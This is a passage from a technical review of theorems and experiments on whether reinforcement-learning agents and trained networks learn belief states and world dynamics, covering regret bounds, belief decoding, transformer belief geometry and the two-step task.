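In other environments, fair bets are much more informative. Suppose an agent in the tiger problem has heard so many sounds from the left that it is practically certain of the tiger's position. It can then consider bets such as "at least 43 of the next 50 sounds will come from the left". A perfect agent accepts these bets up to the median number of sounds from the left and rejects them above it, so its answers reveal the accuracy of the sounds to within about 0.02. These bets are more informative because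 the tiger's position produces a new random sound every time the agent listens, while the lamp in the box makes only one random choice.

### Bets against lotteries

For the lamp box, the observer can find the probabilities by changing the bets. Nayebi lets the agent choose between a bet on the event and an independent lottery with a known chance of winning. If the lottery has a 75% chance of winning, an agent that knows r is 0.6 prefers it to a bet on green, while an agent that knows r is 0.9 prefers the bet.

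The observer offers K lotteries with evenly spaced chances and counts how often the agent prefers the event. After a single sound from the left in the tiger problem, the chance of another is 0.745. With ten lotteries at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, a perfect agent prefers the event to the seven lotteries below 0.745, so the estimate is 7/10. Nayebi proves that the average squared error is at most twice the average regret plus 1/(4K²). With ten lotteries and an average regret of 0.02, this allows a typical error of about 0.21, which is rather loose, partly because choosing wrongly between two nearly equal chances adds very little regret.

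This procedure recovers the predictive state, but the observer has to repeat it for every history and every test of interest. A single number such as 0.745 shows what the agent expects next but does not determine the dynamics, because it is consistent with more than one hearing accuracy.

Nayebi's next theorem recovers the dynamics by combining answers from several histories. It relies on the linear structure of predictive states, in which the weights on the core probabilities are the same after every history. In the tiger problem, let p be the chance that the next sound comes from the left. The chance of two sounds from the left in a row is then

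x p + y (1 − p)

for some fixed x and y. At the start, an agent that knows the game puts the chance of one sound from the left at 0.5 and the chance of two at 0.3725. After hearing one from the left, it puts these chances at 0.745 and 0.6175. These two histories give two equations, with the solution x = 0.8725 and y = −0.1275. Since y equals −0.85 × 0.15, the observer can work out that the accuracy is 0.85, or 0.15 with the two sides swapped.

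One history would have given only one equation for two unknown weights, so the theorem requires as many suitably different histories as there are core probabilities. The observer must repeat this for every action and observation, including opening doors. Because the tests specify the actions, the observer also recovers weights for actions that the agent would normally avoid.

The guarantee requires an almost perfect agent. In the tiger problem, with two histories that each have a lead of two, one on each side, Nayebi's condition holds only if average regret is below about 0.2%. With the two histories from the calculation above, regret must be below about 0.025%, because their probabilities are closer together and small errors matter more. Any environment with finitely many hidden states has the required linear structure, so in practice the difficult parts are finding the core tests, getting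 the agent into the right histories and finding an agent this good. Nayebi expects the conditions to hold in restricted settings that someone can reset.

### What the agent must remember

Another of Nayebi's theorems concerns memory. Suppose the tiger agent's hearing is 80% accurate. In one history it has heard ten sounds from the left, and in another it has heard ten from the right and then one from the left. Both histories end with the same sound, but the chance that the next sound comes from the left is almost exactly 0.8 after the first and 0.2 after the second.

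An agent that remembers only the last sound has to treat the two histories alike. Let q be the probability that it bets on a sound from the left. In the first history it bets wrongly with probability 1 − q, so its regret is 0.75(1 − q). In the second it bets wrongly with probability q, so its regret is 0.75q. The average over the two histories is 0.375 for every value of q. If such pairs and bets make up a tenth of the agent's evaluation, merging the histories gives it an average regret of at least 0.0375.

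An agent with low regret must therefore have a memory that distinguishes such histories, as long as its evaluation includes them often enough. Like Wentworth's result, the theorem shows that a capable agent must track its situation, but it doesn't require optimal choices, and it quantifies how much regret each failure to remember adds.

The required memory can be coarser than a belief. If the event has probability 0.9 after one history and 0.6 after another, the agent should say yes both times, so merging the two histories in memory adds no regret on fair bets. Nayebi proves that if two agents have vanishing regret and remember nothing beyond what the lopsided bets require, they must divide the histories in the same way, up to a relabelling. The theorem lets memory be any function of the complete history, but an agent that can update only from its previous memory may have to keep extra distinctions,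 as the traveller does when carrying a message through a corridor.

None of this requires the memory to contain the dynamics. The tiger counter meets the theorem's requirements without storing the accuracy. The agent may need the accuracy to answer some bets. For instance, after one sound from the left, it should bet on two more in a row only if the accuracy is above about 0.789. But the accuracy can be part of the rule that turns the count into an answer, and that rule can stay fixed while the count changes.

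Memory does have to carry information about the dynamics when the dynamics are among the unknowns. Nayebi considers agents that face several regimes. Suppose an operator has worked with a machine long enough to learn whether its parts break 10% or 30% of the time, and has just replaced both parts. If she runs five cycles without looking, the fifth product will be good with probability 0.63 at the lower rate and 0.34 at the higher one. An operator who has forgotten which kind of machine it is must give the same answer in both cases, so her average regret is at least 0.21. Her memory must therefore record the regime, though a single word would be enough.

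### What counts as a predictive world model

Nayebi defines a predictive world model as any internal mechanism sufficient to determine or approximate the probabilities of the tests. This is a reasonable definition for an agent that never sees the hidden state, but it covers several different kinds of mechanism. One that works for all histories and action sequences must both track the agent's situation and contain the dynamics, at least as far as they affect observations, while one that works for only a handful of tests may do very little of either.

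The definition also makes it easy to confuse the two kinds of knowledge. Nayebi writes that the belief state is one representation of the predictive state in a finite POMDP, but this is true only for someone who also has T and O. He claims in his abstract that low regret forces "world models, belief-like memory" and other structure, but the part about hidden states rests on separate theorems with different premises. The memory theorem is about tracking, while the theorem that recovers the weights is about dynamics. An agent that satisfies the second theorem's premise must also track, because it has to give accurate probabilities after several different histories.

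### Resets and repeated probing

The lamp box hides r because the lamp's color is chosen at random only once. If the agent could reset the box, an observer could use bets about many attempts. "Green in at least eight of the next ten attempts" has probability 0.17 if r is 0.6 and 0.93 if r is 0.9, so a good agent would answer differently in the two cases, and fair bets would be enough.

Goyal and Yadav extend the theorem of Richens and colleagues to POMDPs in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*. They assume that the environment resets between episodes, and use the resets to recreate a history and repeatedly test what follows it. They conclude that any agent that is optimal for a sufficiently rich class of goals must implicitly encode a predictive model of the environment's observation dynamics. This is dynamics in Nayebi's sense of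 predicting observations, and the result does not extend to the transition probabilities between particular hidden states.

Regenerating a long history exactly can take very long. In the tiger problem, a particular sequence of seven sounds from the left and three from the right occurs about once in 1,850 attempts. Any ordering of those ten sounds leads to the same belief, and a sequence with seven from the left and three from the right in some order occurs about once in 15 attempts. Goyal and Yadav go further and accept any history whose belief is close enough to the target. They find that this adds only a small, bounded error and exponentially reduces the number of samples.

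The shortcut requires a way to judge which histories lead to similar beliefs. In the tiger problem, a count is enough, but in general this takes knowledge of the dynamics, which the observer may not have at the outset. The assumption of resets is also restrictive. An operator can reset her machine by replacing both parts, but she can't reset a customer who has stopped buying. Optimality is a strong assumption too, because a bound for optimal agents gives no guarantee for agents that are merely good.

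### Hidden dynamics that no observation can settle

Even perfect predictions of observations may fit more than one account of what is hidden. Suppose a machine has a lamp that shows green or red in each cycle, each with probability 1/2 and independently of everything else. On one account, the machine contains a switch that never moves, and its position has no effect on the lamp. On another, the switch moves to green or red with equal probability in every cycle, and the lamp shows its position. The two accounts have different transition and observation tables, but they give every sequence of colours the same probability.

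The same reasoning applies to any two models that agree on the probability of every test after every history. A policy that depends only on the history will achieve any goal about observations with the same probability in both. The best policies are therefore the same, and no observer can tell from an agent's choices which model is right. Goals about observations can at most narrow the dynamics down to a set of models that produce the same observations. In the simplest cases, these models differ only in the names of the hidden states, as when someone swaps left and right in the tiger problem.

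The two accounts of the lamp fit a perfect agent's choices equally well. Lu and colleagues raise a different problem, in which an observer can construct a false environment that makes a poor agent's choices look competent.

Beliefs have the same ambiguity. On the second account, an operator who sees a green lamp should be certain of the switch's position, while on the first she should learn nothing about it. She would predict the lamp equally well with either belief. Whether an agent's belief is correct therefore depends on the choice of hidden states, which the agent's experience may not determine.

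Cifuentes's theorem avoids the limit because its goals refer to the hidden states. "The switch stays where it is during the next cycle" has probability 1 on the first account and 1/2 on the second, so an agent that is good at such goals must know which account is true. It couldn't have learned this from the lamp. Someone would have had to build the knowledge in or train the agent with a success signal that depended on the switch, and such a signal is itself an observation of the hidden state. Avalos and colleagues' system had this kind of advantage, because it had access to the true hidden states during training. Agents that learn only from what they observe often can't satisfy the theorem's premise, and the theorem then implies nothing about them.

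When the state is hidden, "knowing the dynamics" can therefore mean either knowing T and O for one particular description of the hidden states or being able to predict the next observation from the history and the action. Zhu calls the second an observational dynamics model, and it needs no account of hidden states. Goals about observations can provide evidence only for this second kind of knowledge.

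Some questions can't be answered even with complete knowledge of the transition probabilities. Nayebi gives an example with a visible state, in which either of two actions leads to 0 or 1 with equal probability. In one version, a coin toss alone decides the next state. In the other, the second action reverses the result. If an agent takes the first action and lands in 1, the second action would have led to 1 in the first version and 0 in the second. The transition probabilities are the same in both, so even perfect performance on the bets could not distinguish the two versions.

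The results for hidden states compare as follows. "Tracking" here means information about the agent's current situation.

| Result | Main premises | Goals | What follows | Tracking or dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cifuentes, hidden states | Failure rate below 1/2 on all goals up to a given depth; every state reachable | Sequences of true states and actions, with no deadline | An observer can recover the transition probabilities | Dynamics, without observation probabilities |
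| Cifuentes, remark | Optimal agent; all states look the same | Goals about observations | An observer can't recover the transition probabilities | Neither |
| Nayebi, wrong bets | Low average regret; lopsided bets of both kinds | Fair bets on future observations | The agent gives mostly right answers to lopsided bets | As much of each as the bets test |
| Nayebi, limit of fair bets | Optimal answers | Fair bets on future observations | Different predictive states can give the same answers | Neither, in general |
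| Nayebi, lotteries | Low average regret | Choices between an event and lotteries with known chances | An observer can estimate the predictive state after each history tested | Tracking; dynamics only as far as the tests reach |
| Nayebi, update weights | Very low average regret; linear structure; enough different histories | The same choices, including tests one step longer | An observer can recover the rules that update the predictions | Dynamics, up to models with the same observations; the premise also requires tracking |
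| Nayebi, memory | Low regret on pairs of histories with the same last observation | Fair bets with opposite, confident answers | Memory must keep the two histories apart | Tracking |
| Goyal and Yadav | Optimal agent; episodic resets | A sufficiently rich class of goals | The agent encodes a predictive model of observations | Dynamics, up to models with the same observations |

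## Experiments that look for beliefs inside trained networks

Nayebi's memory theorem implies that a capable agent's memory must distinguish histories that call for opposite bets. Researchers can look for such a memory directly in a neural network because they can record the activity of every unit. Several groups have done this since about 2020, and their results are often cited as evidence that networks learn world models. Nearly all the experiments measure tracking, and whether they also provide evidence about dynamics depends mostly on the training signal.

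### How decoding works

A decoding experiment needs an environment whose transition and observation probabilities the researcher knows. She runs the trained network through many histories, records its activity after each one, and uses the belief update to compute the correct belief for each history. Then she fits a function, called a decoder, that predicts the belief from the activity. If the decoder works on histories that she left out of the fitting, the network's activity determines the belief, at least approximately.

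The researcher supplies the dynamics in this procedure. Suppose she decodes beliefs from the notebook of the operator who records only how many cycles ago the machine was new. The entries are the same whether parts break 10% or 30% of the time, but the correct beliefs differ, so she would fit a different decoder in each case. Both decoders would be perfect, so a decoder's success doesn't show that the notebook contains the breakdown rate. The tiger counter would pass the test in the same way.

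Decoding can also exaggerate how well a network tracks the belief. The belief is a function of the history, so a flexible enough decoder can recover it from any memory that keeps the whole history. It could recover the belief from a tape recording of every sound in the tiger game, for example, but the decoder would be doing all the counting. Researchers guard against this by using only linear decoders, by running the same test on untrained networks, or by checking whether they can also predict the network's activity from the belief. Each precaution has a drawback. A linear decoder, for instance, would fit the notebook imperfectly, because the probability that both parts still work after n cycles is 0.81ⁿ, which isn't linear in n.

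### Networks trained to estimate the value of actions

Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, trained recurrent networks, which carry a vector of activity from one step to the next. They used a form of Q-learning, in which the network estimates the discounted reward each action will bring and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. They did not train the networks to predict observations.

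Their simplest environment is the T-Maze, which resembles the corridor where a traveller has to carry a message. The first observation tells the agent whether a treasure lies up or down at the far end of a 50-step corridor. The agent receives a reward of 4 for finding the treasure and −0.1 for bumping into a wall, and the discount factor is 0.98.

Lambrechts and colleagues measured tracking by mutual information, the number of bits of information that one quantity provides about another. The T-Maze has 102 combinations of position and layout, and an optimal agent visits them equally often, so perfect tracking would measure log₂ 102, or about 6.67 bits. The researchers tested five recurrent architectures, and the best networks reached about 6.5 bits. In a maze with a 100-step corridor, the best networks reached about 7.0 of a possible 7.66 bits. In the shorter maze, no network that measured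 below 5 bits earned the maximum return.

That is far more tracking than the optimal policy requires. An agent that recognises the junction when it gets there needs to remember only one bit, since it should walk right until then. But the optimal value rises by about 2% with each step, from about 1.46 at the entrance to 4 at the junction, so a network that estimates it accurately must also track its position. As Lambrechts and colleagues point out, estimating values generally takes a richer summary of the history than choosing the best action does. Training a network to estimate values is therefore a better reason to expect tracking than good behaviour alone.

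They found the same pattern where the true belief is uncertain. In one version of the maze, the agent moves in a random direction 30% of the time, and the best policies had at least 4.5 bits of mutual information. In another environment, an agent climbs a mountain with noisy steps and sees only a noisy reading of its altitude. The exact belief is too hard to calculate, so the researchers approximated it with a set of simulated positions generated from the true dynamics. In a harder version, where the agent doesn't know which way it is facing, returns rose sharply as the mutual information went from 2.5 to 4.5 bits.

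The most informative experiment added variables that are irrelevant to the reward. They drift at random, and the agent gets noisy readings of them. During training, the networks came to hold more information about the useful variables and less about the useless ones, and both trends continued long after the policy had become optimal. A network trained on value will thus tend to discard information that doesn't bear on the reward, as the theory of information states allows. This result gives no reason to expect a network to track everything in its surroundings, let alone to learn how everything in them changes.

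Lambrechts and colleagues did not test for knowledge of the dynamics, and mutual information isn't suited to testing for it. Mutual information with the belief is the same for the belief itself and any one-to-one recoding of it, so the measure can't distinguish a memory that stores probabilities from one that stores an equivalent count.

I think the deterministic maze still offers some indirect evidence. Corridor cells look alike, so a network that always registers its position must have an update rule that turns its code for cell 12 into its code for cell 13 when the agent steps right. With a decoder that only names the cells, a researcher could feed the network a move and read off where it leads. This comes close to a transition table, because no probabilities are missing for the decoder to supply. (In the version with random moves, the 30% could again be in the decoder alone.)

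The trained agent mostly walks right, so high mutual information on its usual histories is mainly evidence about the network's updates after that move. Lambrechts and colleagues repeated the measurement with histories from noisier policies, including a completely random one. The mutual information still rose during training, although it was lower when the policy was noisier. The networks' updates therefore work to some extent after moves that the trained agent would rarely make. Q-learning probably helps, since its agents take some random actions during training and so encounter such histories.

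Nearly deterministic transitions may also make the hidden state easy to track. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) constructs a linear recurrent memory that identifies the state with vanishing error under such transitions, and extends the construction to environments that respond to actions. The error counts only how often the memory's top-ranked state is wrong, so a memory could have a low error and still assign inaccurate probabilities to the states.

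### A network that learns to expect a reward

Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, used an even weaker training signal. Their networks choose no actions and output only one number, an estimate of discounted future reward. The researchers asked whether such a network could explain recordings from mouse dopamine neurons, which other scientists had explained by supposing that mice compute beliefs.

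The mice smelled an odour and received a drop of liquid between 1.2 and 2.8 seconds later. In the first version of the task the reward always came. In the second it failed to come 10% of the time, without any signal. Given the distribution of delays in the model, a mouse that has waited almost 2.8 seconds should be certain that a reward is still coming in the first version, but only about 30% sure in the second. Dopamine activity fits this difference. The response to a reward became weaker with longer delays in the first version and stronger in the second, as if late rewards were more surprising when they might never come.

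Hennig and colleagues compared two models. One calculates the belief over 25 hidden states (each a 0.2-second slice of a trial) from the true dynamics and learns only how much reward to expect in each state. The other is a recurrent network of 50 units that receives the odours and rewards and must learn everything else. Both reproduced the dopamine pattern, and their reward prediction errors were nearly identical.

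The researchers then used a linear decoder to look for beliefs in the networks' activity. It explained 61% of the variance in the beliefs for the first version of the task and 67% for the second, compared with 38% and 41% for the same networks before training. Training on a single number had made the activity more informative about the 25 numbers that make up a belief, which wasn't guaranteed.

Networks with only two units also estimated future reward accurately, but beliefs were much harder to decode from them. So a network can estimate future reward well without a memory that resembles the belief. Larger networks develop such a memory anyway, perhaps because they have the capacity for it.

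Beliefs can also be decoded from networks whose internal connections were never trained. Hennig and colleagues took randomly connected networks, adjusted the overall strength of the connections, and trained only the final weights that turn activity into a value estimate. For suitable strengths, these networks predicted reward nearly as well as the fully trained ones and reproduced the dopamine pattern, and a linear decoder could read beliefs from their activity. The random connections preserve traces of recent events, from which a decoder can reconstruct almost any quantity that depends on those events. So neither a match with the animal data nor a successful decoder shows that a network, or a mouse, has learned to compute beliefs.

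A different test did separate trained networks from random ones, without a decoder. After an odour, the correct belief in the second version returns to "waiting for the next odour" just after 14 time steps, when a reward is no longer possible. After a reward, it returns in 10 steps, the shortest gap between trials. The researchers measured how long each network's activity took to settle after each event. All the trained networks took longer after an odour than after a reward. The best random networks took about 200 steps after an odour and nearly as long after a reward.

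Hennig and colleagues call this "belief-like dynamics". The phrase refers to changes in the network's own activity, not in the environment. The test does give a little evidence that the networks also learned something about the environment's dynamics. Networks from the second version settled soon after the last moment when a reward could come, so their update rule had come to include a fact about the environment's timing.

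The evidence covers only situations the networks had encountered in training. Networks trained on the first version never encountered a missing reward. That event had zero probability, so Bayes' theorem defines no belief after it, because the update would divide by zero. Most of these networks eventually settled anyway, but the time they took varied widely.

In another task, rewards were small or large in blocks of five trials, and an agent had to remember which kind of block it was in. The networks distinguished the two kinds during gaps between trials as long as those in training, but not during longer gaps, when a correct belief would still distinguish them. Dynamics recovered from these updates would be right for ordinary gaps and wrong for longer ones.

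### Comparing memories in both directions

An earlier study, *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020), compared networks trained to predict with networks trained to earn reward. It used ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two options with unknown payoffs. Each 20-step episode used newly drawn parameters, such as the bias of a coin. A network trained on many episodes has to learn how to learn about a new coin, which researchers call meta-learning.

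Here the belief is about the coin's bias, which stays fixed during the episode. The agent is like an operator who has to work out which brand of machine she has, so its belief contains information about the dynamics. In a bandit task, the belief also covers what each action would yield. The results don't automatically apply to agents whose hidden state is a position or a broken part.

Mikulik and colleagues tested whether a trained network and an ideal Bayesian agent could simulate each other. They fitted one function to translate the network's memory into the Bayesian agent's state, and another to translate in the opposite direction. They then checked whether the translated states matched the other agent's states and led to the same outputs. Checking outputs improves on decoding alone, because a translation might preserve the state roughly while losing details that affect behaviour.

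The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the ideal agents. Translating the networks' memories into the ideal agents' states worked well, but translating the ideal states into network memories sometimes gave noticeably different outputs. The researchers suspect that the networks store more information than they need. An ideal agent is in the same state after heads, tails, heads as after tails, heads, heads, because only the number of heads and tails matters, but a network may store the two sequences differently.

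In the bandit tasks, untrained networks often matched the ideal states about as well as trained ones. Mikulik and colleagues attribute this to the same echo effect, which is especially strong in the larger networks they used for these tasks (256 units per layer instead of 32). Successfully decoding the ideal states from a reward-trained bandit agent is therefore weak evidence that the agent learned to track them through training.

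The prediction tasks also provide evidence about whether a network has learned how coins vary in general. Suppose that all biases are equally likely and a coin has come up heads three times in four tosses. The correct probability of heads on the next toss is 4/6, or 0.67. If most coins were close to fair, the probability might be 0.54 for the same count, as if ten heads and ten tails had been seen before these four tosses. The count summarizes this coin's tosses, but the rule that turns it into a probability depends on how coins vary. A network that answers 0.67 must therefore have learned something about that variation. The network's predictions already show this, so the researchers didn't need to decode it.

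### Agents that act, with and without a trained predictor

*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, from 2025, is the most direct successor that covers acting agents. It applies the two-way comparison to six families of tasks, including a tiger problem in which the tiger can change doors while the agent listens. One kind of agent learns from reward alone. The other has nearly the same architecture, but its memory learns to predict the next observation and reward, and only the part that chooses actions learns to maximize reward.

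In most tasks both kinds of agent earned close to the optimal return. The agents with a predictor had memories closer to the correct belief, mainly because those memories held less of the excess detail seen in reward-trained agents in the tiger results described earlier. A narrow layer that forces the memory into a few numbers wasn't enough to remove the excess. Letting the reward signal help train the predictive agents' memory didn't bring it any closer to the belief either.

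The difference affected performance in two difficult cases. In the moving tiger problem with unreliable hearing, only the agents with a predictor came close to the optimal return. The other case was a bandit with eleven options. One of the first ten gives a reward of 5 and the other nine give 1. The eleventh gives a small reward whose value indicates which option gives 5. The reward-trained agents learned to choose the eleventh option first, but did not consistently use this information afterward.

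These experiments suggest that training on reward alone often produces adequate tracking, and that training on prediction produces a tidier form of it. They measure knowledge of the dynamics much less directly. The predictive agents have a component trained to predict what follows the action taken, so they have some knowledge of the dynamics by construction, at least for actions that the policy takes often. The reward-trained agents have no such component, and comparing their memories with beliefs can't show whether their weights hold equivalent knowledge. The researchers also tested the agents in changed environments, which is a better way to find out.

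Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Belief Representations for Partially Observable Deep RL*, built an agent that explicitly separates the belief state from the world model. Training begins with recorded experience labelled with the true state. One network learns to compress each state into the features that matter, and another learns to predict the next features and the reward from the current features and the action. The designers then discard the predictive network and keep the compressor. They train a third network to sample features that fit a given history, which amounts to a belief, and finally train a policy to act on those samples.

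In their example, a reward is in one of three boxes, and the agent can ask a sphinx which one for a penalty of 0.2. The finished agent should assign a probability of one third to each box before it asks, and be certain afterwards. A decoder would find this belief easily, because the designers put it there. Its success would not be evidence about the predictive model. The system learned from that model which features to track, but the finished agent no longer has it.

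### Transformers trained to predict the next symbol

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences of symbols from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model is a POMDP without actions or rewards, which moves between hidden states at random and emits a symbol at each move. The network's only training task was to predict the next symbol.

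One of their illustrations is a process that repeats a fixed 0, a fixed 1 and a random digit. An observer who joins at an unknown point should consider 0 and 1 equally likely as the next digit. The same is true after seeing 01, because the next digit must be the random one, and after seeing 10. But the probability that the digit after next is 0 is 1/2 for the newcomer, 1 after 01 and 1/4 after 10. The three beliefs therefore differ even though they give the same prediction for the next digit, and a network that merged them would predict the following digit less accurately.

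Mess3 is a process with three hidden states and three symbols. Each belief about its hidden state is a point in a triangle whose corners each stand for certainty about one state. The beliefs that can arise form a fractal. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the 64 numbers in the transformer's final layer to the correct beliefs, and the fractal appeared in the mapped activity.

Their controls answer the objection that a flexible decoder could produce any picture. The map worked on the 80% of inputs they had left out when fitting it. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the best map sent every input to the centre of the triangle. The pattern also emerged gradually during training, and networks that predicted more accurately had more accurate beliefs.

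In a second process, each third digit records whether the two random digits before it differ. The process has 36 distinct beliefs, many of which give the same next-symbol prediction. No single layer contained them all, but a linear map from all the layers together recovered them. Distances between the decoded beliefs matched distances between the correct beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-symbol predictions. So the network keeps distinctions that matter only for later predictions. The linear encoding is an empirical finding and not a requirement, since someone has hand-built a transformer that solves this process without encoding beliefs linearly.

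Shai and colleagues write that prediction involves learning the hidden structure that generates the data and then inferring which state that structure is in. Their experiment measures the inference about the state. They say they did not test whether the network has a mechanism for Bayesian updating.

The first kind of knowledge is easier to establish because the network outputs probabilities. Multiplying the probability of the next symbol by the probability of the one after it, given the first, gives the probability of both, and the same method works for sequences of any length the network can handle. A transformer that predicts accurately after every history therefore has the observational dynamics of the process, whatever its internal activity looks like.

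Combining the outputs with the decoded beliefs gives even more. In the earlier calculation, an observer of belief updates could find each matrix only up to an unknown scale, because the update divides by the probability of the observation. Here the network's output supplies that probability. For a belief b and a symbol x that leads to the new belief b′,

Mₓ b = Pr(x | b) b′

and everything on the right is available. Three linearly independent beliefs are enough to solve for the matrix Mₓ of a three-state process, and adding up the matrices for all the symbols gives the transition table. This calculation is worked out here and not taken from the experiment. It would recover the dynamics only for the researcher's choice of hidden states, since infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same sequences, as Shai and colleagues note.

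But these dynamics contain no actions, and a world model in the sense used here also has to cover interventions. Suppose a transformer learns from the log of a factory where the operator replaces both parts after every defect. It can predict the log perfectly, including her replacements, without containing any information about what would happen if she ignored a defect. Shai and colleagues' result is still good evidence of tracking, and their training signal guarantees that the network learns something about how the symbols unfold.

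The experiments compare as follows.

| Study | Training signal | Does the network choose actions? | Evidence about tracking | Evidence about dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lambrechts and colleagues | Value of each action | Yes | Up to 6.5 of 6.67 bits about the belief | Not measured; updates partly work after random moves |
| Hennig and colleagues | Future reward | No | Linear decoder explains 61% and 67% of the variance | Only the timing of rewards, indirectly |
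| Mikulik and colleagues, prediction | Next observation | No | Translation works well from network to ideal agent | Predictions match the ideal ones |
| Mikulik and colleagues, bandits | Reward | Yes | Similar, but untrained networks often match as well | Not measured separately from the belief |
| *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* | Reward, with or without prediction | Yes | Closer to the belief with prediction | Trained in for one kind of agent |
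| Shai and colleagues | Next symbol | No | Linear decoder recovers a detailed geometry | Next-symbol predictions, without actions |

### From small processes to larger models

*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) takes up the mechanism that Shai and colleagues left open. It interprets attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different positions in a sequence, as moving information inside the triangle of beliefs until the correct geometry emerges. If this is right, the network builds its belief through something like updating, and doesn't just store a code that happens to correlate with it. That would make the matrix calculation more relevant, because the calculation depends on updates. The setting is still passive prediction.

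*Beliefs in feedback* (2026) treats two agents as machines that respond to each other's signals, and shows that the correct belief about the whole loop contains each agent's belief. A network that predicts the conversation perfectly should therefore track what each agent has learned so far, which is a stronger claim about tracking than earlier work made. But it has the same limitation on dynamics as the network that reads the factory's log. Its data contain only the consequences of signals the agents actually send, so if one agent never sends a certain signal, the network may not learn how the other would respond to it.

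All of these experiments use processes small enough for researchers to calculate the correct beliefs. Shai and colleagues used processes with three to five hidden states and two or three symbols. Nobody has the transition table for the text used to train language models, so researchers can't calculate the correct beliefs that the usual decoder is trained to predict.

Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to get around this with Gemma-2-9B, a language model from Google. After checking the method on a small transformer whose belief geometry he knew, he searched Gemma's activity for groups of features that lie in a triangle or a higher-dimensional equivalent. He found 13 candidates. However, several features can happen to cover a triangle between them even when a point's position in it predicts nothing that the individual features don't. Three of the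 candidates had a clear predictive advantage near the corners, and four had one in the interior. Levinson calls this preliminary evidence. If later tests confirm it, the finding would show that the model keeps graded probabilities over some hidden condition of the text. A researcher would still have to work out what that condition is before asking whether the model represents how it changes.

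## Experiments that test for knowledge of the dynamics

A decoder can show what an agent's memory records about the present. To test whether the agent knows how its environment responds to actions, a researcher has to change something and watch what the agent does before it can learn from new experience. Psychologists have long run such experiments on animals and people, and AI researchers now run them on neural networks.

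### Four things a researcher can change

The tiger counter and the operator's notebook both track perfectly without storing probabilities. Suppose each has a fixed rule that turns its memory into an action. The four main tests for knowledge of the dynamics differ in how well they detect this kind of agent.

A researcher can test for knowledge of the dynamics by changing the reward. If the penalty for meeting the tiger rises from 100 to 1,000, opening a door at a lead of two loses 20.5 on average. An agent that knew how accurate its hearing was could work out that it should listen at least once more. The agent with the counter would keep opening doors at a lead of two until its losses had retrained it, even though its count would be correct the whole time.

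*Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes the traditional animal version, called outcome devaluation. An animal learns to press one lever for one flavour of pellet and a second lever for another. The experimenter then makes one flavour unattractive, for example by pairing it with illness away from the levers, and lets the animal press the levers without delivering any pellets. An animal that knows which lever produces which pellet should now prefer the lever for the other flavour, while one that has learned only how good each lever used to be should treat them alike. Animals usually pass this test at first, but can stop passing it after long training.

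A researcher can also change a transition. When parts broke 10% of the time, the operator's best schedule was to inspect her machine after every seven runs. If they start to break 30% of the time, that schedule earns only 0.09 per cycle, while never stopping the line earns about 0.25. An operator with a model could work this out as soon as she learned the new rate. An operator with only the notebook and the rule "inspect at seven" would have to find out by trial and error. This is a stricter test than changing the reward, because an agent that has memorised which later states usually follow each action could cope with new rewards without knowing the individual steps that lead there.

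A researcher can also ask the agent about an action it would not take. The notebook has no information about what blind replacement would do. If the agent cannot answer questions, the researcher can set it a goal that requires the action, as Richens and colleagues did, or force the action and see whether the agent copes with the result. Kim proposes a research programme of this kind, with altered actions, changes to hidden states and delayed effects that were absent from the model's training.

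Finally, a researcher can edit the agent's internal state and watch its behaviour. The tiger counter responds to this too, and opens a door if the researcher changes its count from zero to two. An edit that changes behaviour shows that the agent uses the edited information, but it is evidence that the agent knows the dynamics only if the agent has to work out consequences that the researcher did not supply.

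### The two-step task

A devaluation test works only once per animal, because the animal soon learns about the new situation. Daw and colleagues introduced the two-step task in 2011 to get evidence from every choice in a long session.

On each trial, the subject first chooses between actions A and B. Action A leads to state a 70% of the time and to state b 30% of the time, and action B does the reverse. Researchers call the 70% transitions common and the 30% transitions rare. Each state offers two further actions, and the subject chooses one and may receive a reward. The chance of reward for each of these four actions drifts slowly between 0.25 and 0.75, so the subject has to keep learning.

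Suppose a subject chooses A and a rare transition takes her to state b, where she gets a reward. A simple model-free learner becomes more likely to choose A again. A subject who knows the transitions should conclude that state b is better than she thought. If she raises its value by 0.1, the value of B rises by 0.07 and the value of A by only 0.03, so she should become more likely to choose B.

Researchers therefore look at how often subjects repeat their first choice. A simple model-free learner repeats it more often after a reward, whether the transition was common or rare. A model-based subject repeats it more often after a rewarded common transition or an unrewarded rare one than in the other two cases. Psychologists took this second pattern as the sign of model-based control. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2016) reports that people typically show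 a mixture of the two patterns.

### Model-free agents with the model-based pattern

Akam and colleagues simulated several kinds of agent on this task. On the original version, a model-based agent earned a reward on 55.7% of trials and a simple model-free agent on 55.8%, so an animal would have little reason to plan. They also studied a simplified version that rewards planning more. In it, common transitions occur 80% of the time, each second state offers a single action, and the chance of reward is 0.8 in one state and 0.2 in the other, with the two values swapping every 50 trials. Here the model-based agent earned a reward on 64.9% of trials and the model-free agent on 59.4%.

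But in the simplified version, the simple model-free agent also produced the model-based pattern, even though its learning rule ignores the transitions. The pattern came from what the agent had learned before each trial. When the agent strongly prefers one action, that action is usually the correct one, and the agent is likely to choose it again next time. Correct choices are also more likely to end in either a common transition with a reward or a rare transition without one, the two combinations after which a model-based subject should repeat its choice. One of these combinations follows 80% of correct choices, compared with 20% of incorrect choices. Sorting trials by transition and reward therefore partly sorts them by how strongly the agent already favoured its action.

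Adding a variable for whether the choice was correct to the analysis removes the spurious effect for the simple model-free agent. The effect for a real model-based agent remains, but shrinks by about a third.

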